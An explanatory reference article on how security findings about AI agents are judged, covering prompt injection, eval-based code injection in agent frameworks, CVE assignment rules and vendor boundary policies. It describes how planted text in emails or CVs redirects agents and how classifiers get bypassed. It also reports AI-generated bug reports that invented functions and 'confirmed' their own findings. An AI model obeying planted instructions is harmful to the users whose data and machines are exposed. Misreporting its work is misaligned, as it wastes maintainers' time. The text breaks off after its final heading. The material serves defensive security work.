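# Evidence standards for security findings about AI agents

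## What separates a finding, a risk pattern and a vulnerability

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a mailbox or running a command, and other software carries them out. Security researchers, scanning tools and AI systems now report large numbers of faults in these programs. The reports vary widely in what they establish, as some identify code that looks dangerous while others demonstrate that an outsider can gain something the program was supposed to withhold. Evidence standards are the written and customary criteria that maintainers, vendors and the keepers of public databases use to tell these reports apart.

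The word "finding" covers any reported security observation before anyone has judged whether it is right or important. Many findings get no further. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft began with thousands of raw findings from AI and ended with 99 checked, private reports to six open-source projects. (That is not an error rate: a raw finding can drop out as a duplicate as easily as a mistake.)

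### How an agent turns text into actions

A language model only produces text. To make it do things, developers use an agent framework, which is software that connects the model to tools, memory and other programs and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. Examples include Microsoft's Semantic Kernel and LangChain. A tool is an ordinary function that the framework makes available to the model, such as one that looks up a booking or writes a file.

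Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the sequence of a tool call for the company's Claude models. The developer sends the model the user's request and a schema giving each tool's name and arguments. If the model picks a tool, it outputs a structured request with the tool's name and a value for each argument. Anthropic writes that "the model never runs anything on its own"; the application extracts the values, runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. The model then either requests another tool, which repeats the loop, or answers the user.

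For security, the most important part of that loop is the hand-over in the middle, where text passes to code. Any number of people may have influenced the text, and the code has permission to log in to the mailbox or write to the disk. Microsoft (2026), writing about flaws in Semantic Kernel, locates the vulnerability in "how the framework and tools trust the parsed data", not in the model.

Prompt injection works through the text a model receives. An application combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and any incoming documents or tool results into one prompt, which the model continues. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains that current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data within the prompt. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user.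 IBM's *How AI can be hacked with prompt injection* gives the definition from NIST, the US standards institute, in which a user enters a prompt that causes the model to perform unintended or unauthorised actions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling a recruiter's screening system to approve it for interview.

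SQL injection, the older attack in David C's title, makes a database run text from a web form as a command. Developers can prevent it by sending the command and the data separately. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have as complete a fix. If he is right, showing that a model followed a planted instruction reveals little about any one product, because the same would be true of most products that use a model. Products differ in what the model can do once it follows the instruction, and David C assesses that risk by imagining the worst an attacker could do with direct control of the agent's tools.

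### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities, exploits and incidents

Security practice distinguishes between several terms that people often use interchangeably. A weakness is a type of mistake. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a community-developed catalogue of weaknesses, defines one as a condition that "under certain circumstances, could contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is a specific flaw in a specific product that somebody can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data. According to the Open Source Security Foundation's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*, a type of flaw has a CWE number, while a specific flaw in a specific product receives a CVE identifier once it is public.

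The CWE catalogue has an entry for prompt injection, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, which 29 vulnerability records cited by mid-November 2026. One of them concerns OpsTree REMS, whose chat assistant would disclose its hidden system prompt to a logged-in user who sent it specially crafted text. That record identifies the product and the affected versions, whereas the CWE entry describes a mistake that any developer might make.

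A risk pattern is more tentative than a finding or a vulnerability. It is a feature of code or design that has led to harm elsewhere but that nobody has yet shown to be exploitable in the product under review.

An exploit is the input or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Researchers usually supply a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that the flaw produces the claimed effect. NIST defines an incident as an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises information or a system without lawful authority, or that breaches security policy. An incident can happen without a vulnerability, for example when someone uses a stolen password. A product can also have a vulnerability for years without an incident.

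The identifiers come from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, a voluntary international effort to catalogue publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. Each CVE record is the public entry for one vulnerability. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the programme authorises organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities or CNAs, to assign identifiers within a defined scope, and many of them are suppliers who do so for their own products. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a separate scheme that rates how severe a flaw would be in technical terms, from 0 to 10, so a high score is not evidence that the flaw exists.

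### Five claims a report can make

A security report about an agent can make any of five claims:

1. A risky pattern is present in the code or design.
2. Input that an attacker controls reaches it.
3. Somebody has produced the harmful effect in a test.
4. The effect crosses a security boundary in a supported configuration of a released product.
5. Attackers have used it.

This ordering is specific to this reference and is not an industry standard. Here, "confirmed vulnerability" means a flaw for which claim 4 holds. CVE records sometimes rest on weaker evidence, because a CVE Numbering Authority needs only "reasonable evidence" to assign an identifier and should lean towards assigning one when it cannot decide. A CVE record alone therefore does not show how much anyone has demonstrated.

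Each claim needs its own evidence, but reporters who have established one often word their reports as if they had established a later one. Events also don't always follow the order of the list. An intrusion may be the first sign that a flaw exists, and attackers sometimes break into a setup that the vendor never supported, which is a real attack but doesn't confirm a vulnerability in the product.

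### The mail agent, claim by claim

A hypothetical open-source agent reads its user's mail. The user types "find last month's invoices", and the model writes a filter expression such as `sender == "billing@example.com" and month == 9`. A search tool passes that expression to `eval`, a built-in Python function that runs any expression it receives as code. This saves the developers from inventing a filter language, but it is risky because `eval` would also run an expression that starts a program.

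A scanner that flags the line containing `eval` has established a risk pattern. The flag doesn't show whether the released version has the search tool switched on, or whether an earlier function already rejects everything except simple comparisons.

A researcher now asks how a stranger's words could reach that line. In a conventional program, she would trace a value from the network through the variables that carry it. Here, the model receives the stranger's mail and generates a new expression, which need not copy anything from the mail and may or may not be influenced by it. By reading the code, she can establish that incoming mail goes into the prompt and that nothing checks the model's output before it reaches `eval`. To learn whether the mail can influence that output, she has to test the agent. She sends it a message asking it to include a nonsense word in its searches, and later finds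 the word in the log of expressions that `eval` received. This is evidence of reachability, meaning that input under an attacker's control can reach the dangerous code, but it doesn't show that the model would pass along anything harmful.

The same version of a software library can create a vulnerability in one application and not in another. Spring's *CVE-2026-40967* (2026) concerns Spring AI, a framework for building AI applications, which in several cases failed to escape parts of a filter expression when translating it into a database's query language. The flaw affects only applications that pass user-supplied input as the filter expression.

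Suppose the researcher next writes an email that leads the model to produce an expression that creates an empty file on her laptop when `eval` runs it. She has a proof of concept, but what it shows depends on how she ran the test. If she called the search function herself with a hostile string, she tested the Python code without the model. If she typed the instruction into the chat window, she only got the agent to do something to her own computer that she could have done without it. She may also have turned off a confirmation dialogue to make the test run smoothly, or used an unreleased development branch. A single success is also little evidence of how often the model would comply.

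To confirm a vulnerability, she installs the current release, keeps the default settings and sends the email from an outside account. When the user asks for last month's invoices, the file appears on the user's machine. A security boundary is a limit on what a party may do that the product promises to enforce or that people reasonably expect it to enforce. Here, the limit is that sending someone an email does not entitle the sender to run programs on the recipient's computer, and a vendor is very unlikely to dispute that. If the documentation instead said that the search tool runs in a throwaway container, cut off from the network and the user's other files, and the empty file appeared only inside that container, `eval` would have behaved the same way, but the sender would not yet have gained anything the vendor had promised to withhold.

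Laboratory work cannot show whether attackers have exploited a vulnerability. That evidence has to come from a victim, such as a message carrying the planted instruction, along with a log of the expression that followed it and the program that the agent's process then started, all outside any researcher's test. One such case establishes that attackers have used the vulnerability, but not how widely. Failing to find a case means little if the agent kept no logs.

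A close real parallel occurred in the Semantic Kernel framework in 2026. Microsoft's researchers built a hotel-finding agent whose search component inserted a city name, chosen by the model, into a Python expression and ran the result with `eval`. (In the invented agent, the model writes the whole expression.) The framework's developers had added a check that rejected expressions containing certain dangerous names, but the researchers found names missing from the list. A single prompt then opened the calculator on the machine running the agent, as a harmless stand-in for any other command. Although the researchers built the agent themselves, its search component came from the released Python package with its default configuration, so the demonstration supports claim 4 for versions before 1.39.4.

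It does not support claim 5. On 20 February 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded exploitation as "none" in the CVE Program's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026), and the exploitation field in Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26030* is also "No". CISA made its entry eleven weeks before Microsoft published the post describing its demonstration, so the entry is not evidence about what happened afterwards. The CVE record also classifies the flaw as code injection, although the attack arrives through a prompt. This is consistent with the caution in CWE's prompt injection entry that the root cause may be a different weakness, particularly with indirect injection.

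### What each error costs

Overclaiming, or presenting a finding as a vulnerability before there is evidence that it is one, takes up maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. ITPro reported that in January 2026 curl's bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws, had already received 20 submissions that year, seven of them within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability. Stenberg had tried asking reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but according to LWN this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting to it. He ended the bounty in January.

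Some of the reports that reached curl were fabricated. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) dissects one that named a nonexistent function and included a made-up debugging session. By the autumn, reports were mostly competent and arrived in large volumes, but in Stenberg's judgement AI was still weak at understanding security context, though great at finding bugs. Each report takes hours to days to assess, and the better ones take longer. Competent reports are a harder problem than fabricated ones because a maintainer can quickly dismiss an imaginary function, but has to work out whether anyone could gain anything by exploiting a real bug. Labelling a vulnerability "confirmed" is not much help. An AI system's report on curl listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and a May 2026 update to *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes Stenberg as finding the word "a little amusing"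 because the AI had done the confirming.

Junk reports also harm honest reporters. In Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026), the security researcher Shubham Shah complains that organisations now take far longer to review legitimate reports. Google stopped accepting submissions to its reward programme for open-source software on 1 October 2026. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* says this followed a significant increase in invalid and irrelevant submissions. Volume alone can do similar damage. In Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, the team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, says its security inbox rose from around nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70.

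Defenders, the people who run the software, must decide what to patch first. TechRadar quoted an IBM executive who expected about 66,000 new vulnerability entries in 2026. If a team spends its week on an `eval` that no attacker can reach, it leaves something else unpatched.

Underclaiming is less noticeable than overclaiming. People can easily dismiss a vulnerability in an agent as prompt injection, a known limitation of all language models, and do nothing. A second flaw in Semantic Kernel shows why that would be a mistake. The framework's developers had accidentally marked a file-download function as a tool that the model could call. An attacker with a planted prompt could use it to write a program from an isolated cloud environment onto the host machine, where it would run the next time the user signed in. The developers fixed this without having to solve prompt injection. They removed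 the marking, which according to Microsoft was enough to break the whole attack chain, and added checks on file paths for programmers who call the function themselves.

Users benefit from such a repair only if they learn that they need it. People who build on a framework may have had no contact with whoever found the flaw. OpenSSF's *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)* explains that a CVE identifier lets people confirm they are discussing the same issue and coordinate their response. The identifier also helps operators who happened to upgrade without hearing of the vulnerability, because they would otherwise have no reason to check for earlier intrusions. Microsoft advised customers to work out when they had installed a vulnerable version and when they had replaced it, and to search that period for signs of intrusion.

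The two errors harm different people, and institutions set their evidence standards according to which error they are trying to avoid. Help Net Security reports that GitHub, whose staff were sorting through theoretical attack scenarios, now requires a working proof of concept with concrete security impact before it treats a submission as complete. A CNA that still cannot decide after a good-faith effort should assign the identifier anyway, so that people have a name under which to discuss the problem. The mail agent finding, which shows reachability but has no exploit yet, could therefore be incomplete by GitHub's standard and still receive an identifier from a CNA.

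## How the CVE rules decide that a vulnerability exists

Before a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) assigns an identifier, it has to decide whether the reported flaw is a vulnerability. The CVE Program's operational rules govern that decision. The current version, 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026 and uses MUST for mandatory instructions, SHOULD for recommended ones and MAY for optional ones. Most of the rules on whether a vulnerability exists use SHOULD, so two CNAs can read the same report about an agent, reach different decisions and both comply with the rules.

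### The definition and the supplier's say

The definition of a vulnerability in section 4.1 has two halves, separated by a semicolon. The first describes "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product that can be exploited", causing harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second describes conditions or behaviours that allow the "violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The rules don't specify whether a flaw has to satisfy both.

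The second half of the definition often fits agents better. Suppose an assistant reads a stranger's email and then forwards the user's bank statement to the stranger. The assistant may contain no faulty code, since the mail reader read the mail, the model produced a well-formed request and the sending tool sent it. Still, hardly anyone would say that strangers should receive the user's bank statements. Because the policy can be implicit, the reporter doesn't need to find it in the documentation, but she does need to persuade a CNA that people reasonably assumed it.

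Under rule 4.1.1, CNAs should agree once a supplier determines that its product has a vulnerability. When Microsoft acknowledged the `eval` flaw in Semantic Kernel, for example, no other CNA had reason to re-examine the demonstration. No equivalent rule applies when a supplier denies a vulnerability.

A supplier's denial still matters, because the CNA with the most appropriate scope gets the first chance to assign an identifier, and that CNA is often the supplier. If the flaw is public and the CNA declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide for itself. If the flaw is still private and the CNA has decided that no vulnerability exists, the person requesting the identifier must open a dispute. A researcher whose report a supplier has rejected may therefore find it easier to get a second opinion after publishing than before.

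### Security impact

Under rule 4.1.2, CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) should not count behaviour that has no security impact as a vulnerability. The rule's examples of impact are greater access for an attacker, lower availability of the target and other breaches of security policy. For example, a user who talks a support chatbot into writing an insulting poem embarrasses the company that runs it but gains no access.

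Prompt injection reports vary a great deal on this point, even when they cite the same weakness. The weakness catalogue's entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, covers products that build prompts so that the model fails to distinguish a user's input from the developer's directives. CWE classifies the entry as a subtype of command injection and still marks it "Incomplete". The entry describes a developer's mistake, while "prompt injection", which CWE lists as an alternative, "attack-oriented" term, describes what an attacker does. A CNA can't determine from either one what the attacker gained.

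GCVE's *CWE 1427* includes a record for the code-hosting platform GitLab, in which an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (a ticket that outsiders should not be able to read). This clearly gives the attacker more access. The record for OpsTree REMS, whose assistant would reveal its hidden system prompt, is a weaker case for a vulnerability. Its severity rating lists a low impact on confidentiality and none on integrity or availability, and according to its description, the leaked instructions would help attackers write further injections. Whether the leak is a security impact depends on whether the prompt contained anything the developers needed to keep secret. VulnCheck, the CNA in that case, assigned an identifier, but another CNA could reasonably have declined.

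Findings about agents often involve several faults, such as a planted instruction, a missing check and an overly powerful function. Under Rule 4.1.10, CNAs should count one vulnerability when several conditions cause it only in combination. A report that lists three "vulnerabilities" in a single attack chain may therefore receive only one identifier, unless the supplier could fix the faults independently.

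### Insecure defaults and documented tools

Agent frameworks often include a server that lets other programs send the agent work. If the server accepts requests from anywhere on the network without a password, anyone who can connect may be able to use the agent's tools. Doing so doesn't require tricking the model, so the only question is whether the supplier's default settings count as a flaw.

The answer used to be short. Version 4.1.0 of the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules* had one sentence on the matter, under which CNAs should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities. Version 4.2.0 keeps that starting point in rule 4.1.3 and adds six sub-rules, along with a warning that such decisions are likely to need judgement and may attract more disputes than others. CNAs must now make reasonable efforts to understand the defaults, and should consider the documentation, general knowledge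 and common uses. Applied to the agent server, the sub-rules give these results:

| How the server is set up | What the CNA should do |
|---|---|
| Open to the network without a password by default; the documentation doesn't mention it | Count it as a vulnerability, because the default is under-documented and allows direct exploitation (4.1.3.2 and 4.1.3.3) |
| Open by default; the documentation consistently explains this and users widely know it | Count it because it allows direct exploitation (4.1.3.3), although the CNA may decide otherwise because the default is well known (4.1.3.4) |
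| Reachable only from the same computer by default; an authorised user opens it to the network through a well-documented setting | Not count it (4.1.3.5) |
| Open by default until the supplier adds a password requirement to address a vulnerability | Agree with the supplier and count it (4.1.3.6) |

The second row is the hardest because its SHOULD and MAY conflict, and the rules don't rank them. The MAY is also new, since the old sentence had no exception for defaults that a supplier had documented. A supplier now has some reason to describe a dangerous default prominently instead of changing it, although a single line in a manual would not make the default "widely-known".

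Some developers want a shell tool that runs whatever command the model requests. If such a tool is documented and off by default, and the user turns it on by following clear instructions, changing that setting should not count as a vulnerability. The user also gains nothing by having the tool run a command on her own computer.

An email that triggers the same tool, by contrast, lets its sender run commands on somebody else's machine, which is a security impact under rule 4.1.2. The supplier may reply that the manual describes the tool, but users told only that it runs commands would not know that strangers can choose the commands. A CNA would have to decide whether the manual's wording warned of that. The case for a vulnerability would be much weaker if the manual stated that anyone able to send content to the agent could run programs on its host.

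### Getting past a filter

Many developers place a classifier in front of the model, a second program that estimates whether incoming text contains planted instructions and blocks it if so. A researcher may be able to reword her instructions until they get through, but under rule 4.1.6, CNAs should not treat the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability. The likely reason is that a classifier of this kind will always miss some wordings, and each new one could otherwise become a separate request for an identifier.

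The rule gives two examples of exceptions. The first is a specific vulnerability in how the developers implemented the technique. For example, if the classifier reads only the first 2,000 characters of an email but the model reads all of it, an attacker can evade the classifier every time by putting the instructions after that point, and the developers can fix this. The second is a technique that is "fundamentally ineffective". The rules set no threshold for ineffectiveness, so if a researcher's rewording beats the classifier nine times in ten, the researcher could argue that the classifier is ineffective, and the supplier could argue that it is merely imperfect.

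This is the other determination rule that changed substantially in August. Under version 4.1.0, the example of an exception was a product that "explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern" and fails. That example would clearly have covered a vendor that advertised protection against instructions in white text on a white background but whose filter missed them. Version 4.2.0 drops the example. The revision history calls the change a clarification, but a reporter can no longer cite this rule when a vendor's filter doesn't work as advertised. She can still rely on section 4.4, which lists the violation of a security "policy or claim" among the matters on which CNAs use their judgement. The new wording also covers techniques for mitigating exploits. In an agent, that arguably includes a line in the system prompt telling the model to ignore commands it finds in documents.

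These rules do not let a supplier dismiss a finding just because it includes a bypass. Semantic Kernel's filter, a list of forbidden names, was a form of imperfect detection. If the researchers had only bypassed it, rule 4.1.6 would have weighed against assigning a CVE identifier. But the framework passed whatever got through the filter to `eval`, so the CVE record describes code injection. A reporter in a similar position should describe what happened after the filter failed.

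Version 4.2.0 of the rules does not apply to earlier decisions, so a count of CVE records for insecure defaults or evaded filters that spans August 2026 combines decisions made under two sets of wording.

### How much evidence is enough

Once a CNA's staff think that a vulnerability exists, rule 4.2.2 sets three conditions for assigning an identifier. The CNA should have "reasonable evidence", somebody must have disclosed the vulnerability publicly or be expected to, and the product must fall within the CNA's scope. The rules do not define reasonable evidence or require a proof of concept.

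The CVE rules also allow records with little detail. A record must list at least one product as "affected" or "unknown", and a product can stay "unknown" permanently if people suspect it is affected but nobody has investigated. Since August, a CNA that cannot yet determine the type or cause of a flaw can publish the record without that information and add it later. This may help with agents, because it can take time to work out whether the flaw was in the prompt, a tool or the permissions.

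The evidence that counts as reasonable should depend on the claim, although the rules don't state this. Someone who reads the agent server's code and finds that it never checks a password has good evidence, because conventional code will behave that way each time it runs. A researcher who reads the mail agent's code and predicts that its model would obey a hostile email has much weaker evidence, because the code doesn't determine the model's output.

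At a forum on AI-assisted discovery that the CVE Program (2026) held on 30 July, Daniel Larson of CISA said that CNAs of last resort, which handle products that no other CNA covers, sometimes have to make decisions based on incomplete or immature technical information. Participants also complained about reports that demonstrated no security impact and reports that ignored a product's threat model, which is the supplier's account of which attackers the product is supposed to resist.

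Under rule 4.2.3, a CNA must not decide whether to assign an identifier solely by the type of technology, and the rule lists artificial intelligence and machine learning among its examples. A CNA therefore cannot refuse an identifier for the email that triggers a shell tool just because language models behave that way. It also cannot assign one just because the flaw involves an AI product, even if the reporter thinks that is enough. In both cases, the CNA has to decide based on impact, defaults and policy.

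Under rule 4.4.3, an undecided CNA should assign the identifier anyway. This applies only to doubtful cases, so it does not cover a reworded injection that merely slipped past a classifier, which rule 4.1.6 already excludes. Under rule 4.1.13, CNAs may recognise new vulnerabilities as society and technology change, as they did when faster computers made old encryption methods unsafe. If a consensus develops around a doubtful kind of issue, the programme must also consider updating its rules.

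This low threshold makes sense if a CVE identifier is chiefly a name. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued this at the July forum, describing the programme as a solution to a naming problem. A mistaken name is fairly easy to correct, because a CNA can later reject the record or mark it "disputed". But readers often take a record to mean more. According to the forum's notes, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable described a CVE record as establishing that a vulnerability exists, which is more than "reasonable evidence" can support.

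### The stricter standard for frontier AI companies

In April 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* quoted Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads CISA's vulnerability response branch, saying that AI companies "should be better represented" in the programme. By August, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had temporary CNA status, which Cerkovnik called "a really big change". The status let them assign identifiers to flaws that their models discover in certain software.

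The conditions appear in the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, an undated document that sets an initial six-month trial followed by a formal review. Besides following the ordinary rules, participants must provide reproducible evidence, have a human validate each finding, classify the weakness completely and identify the product by its repository or download. They must also notify the supplier before going public and should offer a fix or mitigation where feasible. They cannot assign identifiers for products whose suppliers are CNAs. For other suppliers' products, they can assign and publish identifiers after 72 hours if no other CNA has done so, but they must first work with any CNA named in the product's security policy.

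The largest departure from the ordinary rules concerns deployment. Participants must not assign an identifier if the installation that would let untrusted input reach the flaw is technically possible but is unsupported or has no meaningful relevance to real-world security. The document suggests questions that participants can apply to their own models, including whether an environment that permits the attack is "guaranteed or even likely" and whether an attacker who could get that far could also do many more obvious things.

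Requiring human validation addresses the problem Stenberg encountered at curl, where an AI system had "confirmed" its own findings. Reproducible evidence should also keep reports that cite invented functions or imaginary debugging sessions off the public list. This most helps maintainers, as well as operators who would otherwise have to check whether a record applied to them.

The CVE rules' approach leads to delay and some omissions. A model may produce candidate flaws in an afternoon that people need weeks to verify, and until then users have no shared name for the real ones. The rules also do not specify what "reproducible" means for prompt injection. A planted email that works once in five attempts may be reproducible in the sense that other researchers can obtain the same rate, but not in the sense that it works every time.

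The deployment condition could exclude flaws that matter. Suppose the manual for an agent server tells users never to expose it to the internet, but thousands do. Either half of the condition is enough to bar assignment, so a flaw in this unsupported installation would not get an identifier, however many people run it. The ordinary rules would often lead to the same result, because the users changed a documented setting. If the documentation were incomplete, however, an ordinary CNA could treat the case as uncertain and assign an identifier, while a participant in the pilot would still have to ask whether the installation was supported.

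The difference is easier to justify given who is reporting. The ordinary rules cover hundreds of CNAs, including small open-source projects, and requiring reproducible evidence from all of them would leave many real flaws without CVE IDs. A frontier AI company has the staff and computing power to test its findings, and can produce enough of them to overwhelm everyone downstream if it reports them untested. The pilot does not settle what happens when a participant remains unsure whether an exposed installation matters, because rule 4.4.3, which favours assignment, still applies to participants.

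### The working group's missing playbook

The operational rules do not mention prompt injection. The programme has an AI working group that set out to fill this gap. As of 8 January 2025, according to minutes of the board that approves the rules, the group was drafting a document to clarify the programme's stance on identifiers for AI-related vulnerabilities (CVE Board, 2025). The board wanted to explain the reasoning early so that formal guidance would not come as a surprise, and agreed to draft a blog post with the group.

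By 1 October, a draft playbook existed for organisations that release AI-enabled products. The CVE Board (2025) recorded that it covered prompt injection and deserialisation flaws. Deserialisation turns stored data back into live program objects, and it can run an attacker's code if a model file is malicious. The group's main point was that most issues arise in the applications that use models, not in the models themselves. This fits Microsoft's account of Semantic Kernel and means that a CNA should look for the product that acted on the model's output. Board members discussed whether to publish a white paper or a blog post, and called for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits.

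It is unclear whether the group ever published the playbook. It does not appear in the notes of the July 2026 forum or among the documents that the August 2026 rules recommend to CNAs. Without it, a CNA with a prompt injection report has the general rules, the guidance attached to CWE-1427 and its own judgement.

### What two studies of public records found

CNAs and maintainers have now published enough records for researchers to study. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected GitHub Security Advisories from January 2025 to January 2026. Open-source projects use these notices to announce flaws. The researchers searched for words such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain" and found 295 advisories affecting 133 packages. They then read each package's documentation and found that 35 of the advisories were for packages whose main purpose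 was unrelated to language models.

The advisories cited 99 different CWE numbers. Code injection was the most common, with 24 occurrences, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialisation with 22 each. Shifat and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of new kinds of coding mistake specific to language models. This is useful to people who fix code, because existing remedies still apply. It is less informative about whether the attacks are new, because advisory writers chose the labels from an existing catalogue, which tends to make unfamiliar flaws look familiar.

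For the second part of the study, the researchers drew 100 advisories at random from the 260 with a definite or possible connection to language models. Two of them independently labelled each one with the risk categories that OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes for applications built on language models. An advisory could have several labels. Their agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The most common labels were:

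| OWASP category | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency (too much autonomy or permission) | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption of resources | 17 |
| Improper handling of the model's output | 12 |

The supply chain figure needs some caution because OWASP's category covers compromised models, data, tools or dependencies, and nearly every package in the sample is a dependency of something else. The label may therefore reflect how open-source packages depend on each other more than how attackers get in.

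Seven advisories carried the labels for prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency together. One of them described the mail agent's problem in released software. An attacker's text influenced the arguments that the model gave to a tool, and the tool passed them on for execution unchecked. Another advisory described the same path in a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to external tools and data.

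Official labels rarely record this path. The researchers found prompt injection in 18 of the 100 advisories, but CWE-1427 is not in their list of weakness labels that accompanied it four or more times, so at most three of the 18 can have carried that label. Command injection accompanied prompt injection five times, and cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs an attacker's script, four times. The labels may still be correct, because CWE's guidance allows for a different root cause. But someone who searches public databases for CWE-1427 will miss most of the flaws that attackers can reach through a prompt.

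In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) sorted about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 using a system in which one AI agent proposes an answer and another criticises it. The system marked 1.57% of the records as relevant to AI. It classified about 1.05% of all records (roughly 1,340) as traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain and 0.52% (roughly 670) as involving attacks on AI itself.

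Both studies find more ordinary software flaws than attacks specific to AI. But Maugeri's percentages are small enough that modest classification errors could distort them. If his system had wrongly placed one in every 200 unrelated records in the category for attacks on AI, about 630 records would be there by mistake, nearly as many as the category contains. Maugeri recommends adding fuller sources, such as the complete text of advisories, and using more advanced models.

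Definitions affect the counts even more than errors do. The security vendor Fluency Security counted four AI-related CVEs for 2024, all of them prompt injection, excluding what it considered secondary tooling. Black Kite's *The AI Factor*, citing a report by the security company Trend Micro, gives a figure of about 1,600 for the same year. A claim that AI vulnerabilities are rare or growing rapidly therefore means little without the rule used to count them.

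### What never reaches the records

Vulnerabilities that involve language models are hard to count, partly because the records have no field for them. Shifat and colleagues found nothing in the structured data of GitHub's advisories to show that a language model was involved or that its output carried the attack. The CVE rules also do not require a record to name the model that a researcher tested. For an ordinary flaw, the product's version usually identifies the code at fault, but the same version of an agent may resist a planted instruction with one model and follow it with another.

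A record can also leave out what the attacker gains. One of the most recent entries under CWE-1427 concerns DeepSeek-Reasonix. Its summary, reproduced on CWE's page, names a function and describes the result of manipulating it as improper neutralisation of input for a language model, which just repeats the name of the weakness. Only the address of a linked page suggests that the attack ended in command execution. The record lists affected versions from 2.0 onwards, but the title of the linked submission names version 1.17.8. Readers would have to follow the links to learn what somebody had demonstrated and on which release.

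Other flaws never get a record. Under its assignment policy, OpenAI (2025) generally does not reserve identifiers for flaws on its own servers. This is consistent with the rules, which recommend assignment mainly where a flaw could cause significant harm or where people outside the supplier need to act. Users of a hosted agent have nothing to install, but they also get no public record that their data may have been exposed. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safety restrictions, and directs people to report them elsewhere. It assigns identifiers only to exploitable and "important" security issues, which is a stricter standard than reasonable evidence. Flaws in agents that a company builds only for its own staff are missing too, because rule 4.2.10 advises against identifiers for products that were never publicly available.

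Some findings never reach the vendor. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 vendors and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18% explicitly mentioned AI risks in their policies, so a researcher with a prompt injection finding often cannot tell whether the vendor would accept it. An agent product with no CVE records may therefore still have vulnerabilities that researchers had no way to report to the vendor.

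## How vendors define the security boundary an attack must cross

Suppose a researcher finds a sentence that makes an agent delete a file every time. If she types it into her own chat window and the agent deletes her file, it has done something she was entitled to ask for. If she emails it to a stranger and his agent deletes his file, she has attacked him, because she had no right to delete it. The agent's logs could look almost identical in both cases, and repeating the test a hundred times wouldn't distinguish them.

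An attack can only cross a security boundary that someone has defined or assumed. The CVE rules accept both explicit and implicit policies. Vendors write most of the explicit policies in their bug bounty rules, severity guides and manuals.

### Writing a boundary claim

A boundary claim states what an attacker obtained and why he had no right to it. It has five parts, which a researcher testing the hypothetical mail agent might fill in like this:

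| Part of the claim | Mail agent example |
|---|---|
| Attacker | A stranger to the user |
| Starting access | He can send email to her address, but has no account on her computer |
| Asset | A bank statement in her mailbox |
| Forbidden effect | The agent forwards the statement to him |
| User action required | She asks the agent to summarise the day's mail |

An attack may not cross a security boundary if the attacker must first edit the agent's settings file on the user's computer. Anyone who can do that already controls the agent and probably much else, so the attack gives them little new access. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, and its *Security trust model* tells readers to treat anyone who can modify the agent's configuration as a trusted operator. Google (2023) applied a related test in its first reward criteria for AI products, which excluded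 using a product to do something harmful that other tools already made possible.

The user's action is easy to leave out because it seems like part of the set-up. But asking a mail agent for a summary is ordinary use, while clicking through a warning that displays the exact command is a decision, and the vendor has to guess which one the attack required if the claim mentions neither. LangChain's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (February 2026) asks reporters to state what an attacker could gain and any prerequisites, which covers most of the table.

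A vendor can also describe a boundary precisely enough for researchers to check their own results. OpenAI lets its models run Python code in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of its systems. As of November 2025, the rules of OpenAI's security bounty listed running code there as an intended feature. Anyone claiming to have escaped the sandbox had to include the output of `uname -a`, which prints operating system details. The rules showed what that output looks like inside the sandbox, including a telltale kernel version from 2016. A researcher who sees the same output has really run code, but only inside the sandbox.

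### Four events under six vendors' policies

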